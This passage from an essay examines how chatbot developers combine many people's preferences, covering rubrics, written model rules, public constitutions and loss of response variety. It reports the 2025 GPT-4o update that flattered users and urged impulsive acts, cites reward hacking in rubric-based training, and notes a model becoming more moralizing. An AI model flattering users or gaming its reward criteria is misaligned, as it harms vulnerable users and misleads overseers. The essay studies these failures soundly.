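The hardest objection concerns people who give no labels. Suppose a grieving user wants help writing to a sister about their mother's estate and prefers drafts that put all the blame on the sister. A reward fitted to the user's choices will favor those drafts and give the sister's preferences no weight. The pet in the earlier question about discipline is in the same position. A single reward fitted to everyone's labels isn't designed to protect these third parties either, but it at least takes other labelers' reactions into account.

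### Personal rewards within common limits

The standard reply is that a chatbot can adapt to each user within limits that apply to everyone. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues called this "personalisation within bounds" in the title of a 2023 paper. The policy would choose the response with the highest r_i(x, y) among those that pass the same test for every user. The user's weights would determine whether a condolence is brief or warm, but a list of ways to hurt a pet would fail the test whatever the weights.

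The limits work only if they are set outside the personal mix. Li and colleagues suggest that the shared part of their user embedding can capture preferences people have in common on subjects such as factuality and safety. The shared part helps with newcomers, but a large enough personal offset can outweigh it, so it can't serve as a limit. It also comes from the labelers, so it doesn't protect third parties they overlooked.

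Legislatures can set the legal limits, but developers currently make most of the remaining decisions through written rules and instructions to labelers. Developers could share that power with representative panels and with the people a response affects, including those who never use the chatbot, as Tan and colleagues propose for the standards of a good assistant.

This reply seems right for condolences, but it doesn't settle the pet owner's question. In that case people disagree about the limit itself, and giving each person their own limit would mean having none, so a developer still has to combine their views into one answer.

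## Released models: user ratings, written rules and lost variety

Developers of released chatbots also have to turn many people's views into one answer, and they now use more than human comparisons to do it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sorts current rewards into three kinds, based on human feedback (as in RLHF), automatic checks (such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution) or rubrics (lists of explicit criteria). With a rubric, a language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and software combines the results into one number.

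### What developers reward in 2026

Automatic checks mostly avoid the problem of differing preferences, because the answer to a sum is right or wrong whoever reads it. But they don't determine how long or how friendly the answer should be, and they can't grade a condolence message.

Some developers publish their training methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with all three kinds of reward. Fixed rules check logic and code, and a language model checks answers in science and mathematics. For tasks with no checkable answer, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response. This reward model is trained on preference pairs, much as in RLHF. For research reports, a language model marks each criterion in a rubric as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied.

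*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the separate reward model. The model being trained also judges the responses using rubrics, and training improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs very few human labels.

OpenAI and Anthropic say too little about their training to show how much one labeler's choice still counts. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it combines rewards for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with its written rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that training aimed at the values in the company's constitution, and that hired workers still choose between responses.

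Rubrics seem to work best alongside other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which a mix of automatic checks and rubrics did better than either alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) finds signs of such mixtures in several developers' technical reports.

A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but it moves the disagreement to an earlier stage, when the rubric is written. If 70 of 100 labelers prefer a secular condolence to a religious one, a reward model learns a limited gap between their scores. If the rubric's author writes "offers comfort without religious language", a religious condolence fails that criterion, and there are no dissenting labels to reduce the penalty.

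A policy can also learn to satisfy the criteria without getting better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while equally strong judges without the rubrics preferred the version from before training. All the judges were language models, so the result shows that the two ways of judging conflict, but not which one people would agree with.

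### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user approval failing as a reward is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

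Such clicks have a real advantage over hired labelers' choices, because a user knows what they asked and why.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

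The update had scored well on OpenAI's prepared test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favorable results and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

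The trial with users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It was unlikely to catch the problem because the new reward had already trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how suddenly that can happen. A user shares a bad business plan. The main reward scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1, the candid reply's total advantage is

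1 − 2w

The candid reply's reward is 0.2 higher than the other reply's at w = 0.4 and 0.2 lower at w = 0.6. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes either reply equally often, the best policy's share of candid replies falls from 88% to 12%. A developer who tested several small changes separately could easily miss a reversal like this.

### What a click measures

OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases. The models trained on PRISM labels also became more sycophantic, even though no thumbs button was involved. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who worked on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI. Lowe thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because developers don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

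It may make sense to treat thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differently. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up can mean that the reply was useful or merely pleasant.

Part of the problem is that one person's opinion of a reply can change. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may wish a year later that the chatbot had pointed out the flaw, but a rating clicked at the time records only the first opinion. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction is a better target but harder to measure, because how people feel after a year depends on much more than one reply.

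The rest is disagreement between people, where clicks have the same weakness as other labels. Suppose 95 of 100 users find flattery mildly pleasant, but the other five are in a crisis and encouragement to act on impulse could do them serious harm. The clicks would favor flattery by at least 95 to 5. They could be unanimous, because people in a crisis may well click thumbs-up when the chatbot endorses their anger, whereas the poorer students in the college-admissions example voted for what they needed.

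A user's approval is decent evidence that a reply answered the question, but poor evidence that it was good for the user, particularly when the conversation is about a decision or a grievance. Correcting for flattery can also go too far. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but slightly more likely to be discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

### Rules a model can read

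OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI released the update because no launch test checked for it.

Still, a good part of a chatbot's objective can be written down in such a document, which challenges the premise that nobody can write down what good behavior is. The table-cleaning robot needed a formula because it could read only its sensors, whereas a language model can read "be warm, but don't tell white lies" and apply it to a case its author never thought of.

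OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but can't determine which trade-offs to make where people disagree about values. The company calls honesty a good value but not a complete decision procedure, so the Spec names conflicts, such as the one between warmth and honesty, and gives examples of how to resolve them. In one example, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify it ethically.

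When instructions conflict, the Spec ranks them by authority. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, apply no matter what a user or an outside developer asks for. Defaults apply until somebody changes them. For instance, a user can override the default against abuse by asking for a harsh "roast". Some defaults, such as tone, can also shift with the context, but only an explicit instruction can change the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity.

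This is a sensible way to handle the two condolences. The chatbot can start with a neutral reply and switch to a religious one when the user mentions a funeral mass, so the developer doesn't have to decide which is better. The approach works less well for the pet owner's question, because somebody still has to decide whether refusing is a hard rule or a default.

OpenAI decides what its Spec says. Any employee can propose changes, dozens have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI says that writing the trade-offs down precisely often produced real consensus, but this was consensus among its own employees.

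A model also has to interpret written rules. Its understanding of a word like "respectful" may come from earlier training on human preferences, in which case the rules don't fully replace preference labels. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and partly because models can learn the right behavior for the wrong reasons.

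### A constitution from the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's rules. Saffron Huang and colleagues described the results in the 2024 paper *Collective Constitutional AI*. The sample was similar to the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

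Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote. It found two groups, which agreed on most statements. The researchers favored statements that had support in both groups, using a score that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has three times as many members as the other. A statement that 80% of each group supports scores

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Under this rule, a large group can't outvote a small one. If 99% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one support a statement, it scores about 0.30, even though it has slightly more support overall (82% against 80%).

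The researchers merged duplicates and rewrote the chosen statements as principles for Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with the company's own, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

They then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. On contentious prompts, it tended to reframe the subject positively where the other model refused.

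The experiment shows that members of the public can write usable rules without making a model worse, but it is less informative about disagreement. The scoring rule protects the smaller group by leaving out statements that divide the groups, so the constitution has no rule for the questions where people most need one. Some participants proposed putting the common good ahead of individual liberty, others proposed the reverse, and neither view could gain broad support. When a user's request depends on that choice, the model has to make it using whatever else it has learned. Anthropic's staff also chose the method, merged the statements and decided how to train on them.

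### What OpenAI did with public disagreement

OpenAI gathered views from about 1,000 people in pilot studies, which influenced some changes to the Model Spec in February 2025, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort, published that August, in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries judged responses to prompts on which reasonable people might differ. A third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

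Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. Three of the responses were designed to represent different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

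The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from shared training rather than the Spec's text. The average also includes subjects on which almost nobody objects.

Researchers and an automated system turned the gaps into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describe the same outcome.

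| Subject | What participants favored | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted, whatever the topic or politician |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Allowing more of it | Refused, because of the risk of mass targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowing it | Deferred, pending research and safeguards |

The adopted change clarified a rule that OpenAI already had. The refusal may well be right. One tailored political message looks harmless to the participant judging it, but a developer has to consider what happens when a campaign orders ten million of them. OpenAI gives this reason itself, and notes that participants judged each behavior without weighing it against other principles. But the refusal also means that participants, who supplied evidence but had no vote, had the least effect where they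 disagreed most with the company.

The project focused on preferences that participants shared, and OpenAI left disagreements among them for future research. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### Asking people for their reasons

Comparisons leave out why people choose as they do, as Tan and colleagues complained. The same participants also gave some of their reasons, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned into a public dataset. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, each person rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. The cleaned data has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

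The full version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should leave out moral and religious commentary, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context.

To score a response, the researchers add up a contribution from each criterion it meets:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

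and divide the total by the highest score possible. The fourth root keeps widely rated criteria from dominating. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 10, and so does a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10. But the average can hide a conflict completely. If eight people rate "include a prayer" at 10 and eight rate it at −10, it contributes nothing, exactly as if nobody cared. The ratings record the disagreement, and the score then loses it.

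A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. In one of their examples, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list requires the chatbot to avoid expressing personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would defend the second criterion, but it is in tension with the first and takes a side on what may be the belief the parent wants to discuss.

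To test whether these reasons predict other people's choices, the researchers wrote new responses to 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, they rewrote the crowd's favorite response twice, once adding material to meet the criteria and once aiming only for general helpfulness. The judges were 685 returning participants and 297 new people from 31 countries, who had seen neither the conversations nor the criteria.

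Both returning and new participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking on about 75% of pairs. This figure is higher because averaging leaves out disagreement. If 60% of people prefer a response, predicting that it ranks higher counts as fully correct.

So the reasons carry over to people who didn't supply them, but only moderately. The test was somewhat favorable, since one of the three responses had been written to satisfy the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues compared their scores with chance and with how often people agreed with one another, but not with a reward model fitted to the rankings, so it is unclear whether stated reasons predict choices any better than earlier choices do.

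The clearer benefit of written criteria is that people can dispute them. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that a critic who objects to a criterion could remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes, which nobody can do with a reward gap of 0.85. They also warn that a model trained on the score could learn to produce long, checklist-like replies, and they present the score mainly as a diagnostic tool.

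### Whose opinions models express

Researchers can also find out what happened to people's disagreements by measuring models before and after training. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues did this in the 2023 paper *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They recorded the probability each of nine models gave to each answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

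The models' answers all differed widely from the public's views, by about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The models tuned on human feedback were less representative overall than models trained only to continue text. Their answers leaned toward the views of liberal, well-educated and higher-income people, and one of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups the models represented worst.

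These results can't isolate the effect of RLHF, though researchers have often cited them as evidence of it. OpenAI trained some of the "human feedback" models only to imitate responses that people had written or rated highly, with no reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-003 also came from a newer base model than the original GPT-3, so its pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text) also differed.

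The untuned models' apparent advantage also has a simpler explanation. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, found that such models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. After the researchers corrected for this, the answers were close to random. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the options will look more like a divided public than a model that is certain of one answer, even though it doesn't represent anyone's views.

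In the 2025 paper *Value Drifts*, Mehar Bhatia and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages better than earlier work had, by measuring the stances in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models' responses throughout training. Supervised tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, largely established the models' values. Later training on common preference datasets rarely changed them much. One likely reason is that the chosen and rejected responses in those datasets usually expressed similar values. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two responses took opposing stances, preference training could change the models' values, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

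Pretraining also affects which responses a reward model scores highly. In the 2026 paper *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Brian Christian and colleagues compared ten public reward models. Those built on Llama gave higher scores to words associated with agency, such as achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave them to words associated with community and affection. The difference remained when the preference data and the training method were the same. Two developers could therefore collect identical labels and still teach their chatbots somewhat different values. The effect is probably larger for developers who, like DeepSeek, use fewer labels and rely more on a model's judgment.

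This changes how to read Meta's five-country survey, in which 21 finished models matched only 41% of people's scores. The models do share a lean, but a survey of finished models can't show which stage of training produced it, and preference training may have contributed less than people often assume.

### Lost variety

Preference training has a clearer effect on how much a model's responses vary. Robert Kirk and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, first published in 2023. They had models summarize Reddit posts after supervised tuning and again after reinforcement learning. When they sampled many summaries of one post, those written after reinforcement learning were much more alike in both wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts lost less variety. Reinforcement learning is the likely cause, since both groups of models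 started from the same supervised model. It also helped the models cope with unfamiliar kinds of text.

A heavier KL penalty did not restore the variety in their experiments, although the formula for the best policy suggests that it should. Real training runs evidently don't always match this idealized formula.

Supervised tuning narrows responses too. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper, measured the variety of creative writing at successive training stages of the open model Tülu 3. On a scale where identical responses score 0%, the base model scored about 45%, falling to about 21% after supervised tuning and about 11% after DPO. Each stage roughly halved the variety, so supervised tuning removed more in absolute terms. Some of the lost variety was of no value to users, because base models also produce text that doesn't address the request.

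The same paper proposes a cause that needs no disagreement at all. Labelers tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even between responses of equal quality. Suppose that this adds α · ln π_ref(y|x) to each response's reward, so that more typical responses earn more. Between two equally good responses, the best policy's odds are then the reference model's odds raised to the power

1 + α/β

If the reference model writes a conventional condolence 60% of the time and an unusual one 40% of the time, then with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the power is 6, and the conventional one appears 92% of the time after training. This would happen even if all labelers had identical tastes, so a narrow range of responses does not by itself show that training has overruled a minority.

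Users can't easily get around this loss of variety by switching chatbots. In the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. Nearly all the responses compared time to a river or a weaver.

How much lost variety matters depends on the request. People asking about a drug dose don't want varied answers. But when users ask for a condolence message, a model with a narrow range of replies may hardly ever produce the one a religious user would have chosen.

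The model can often still produce the missing responses. *Verbalized Sampling* asked models to write several responses at once and state a probability for each, which restored about two thirds of Tülu's original variety without retraining. Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect by asking for responses with diverse values. A mourner who asks for several different condolences may therefore find a religious one among them, but most people ask for only a single response.
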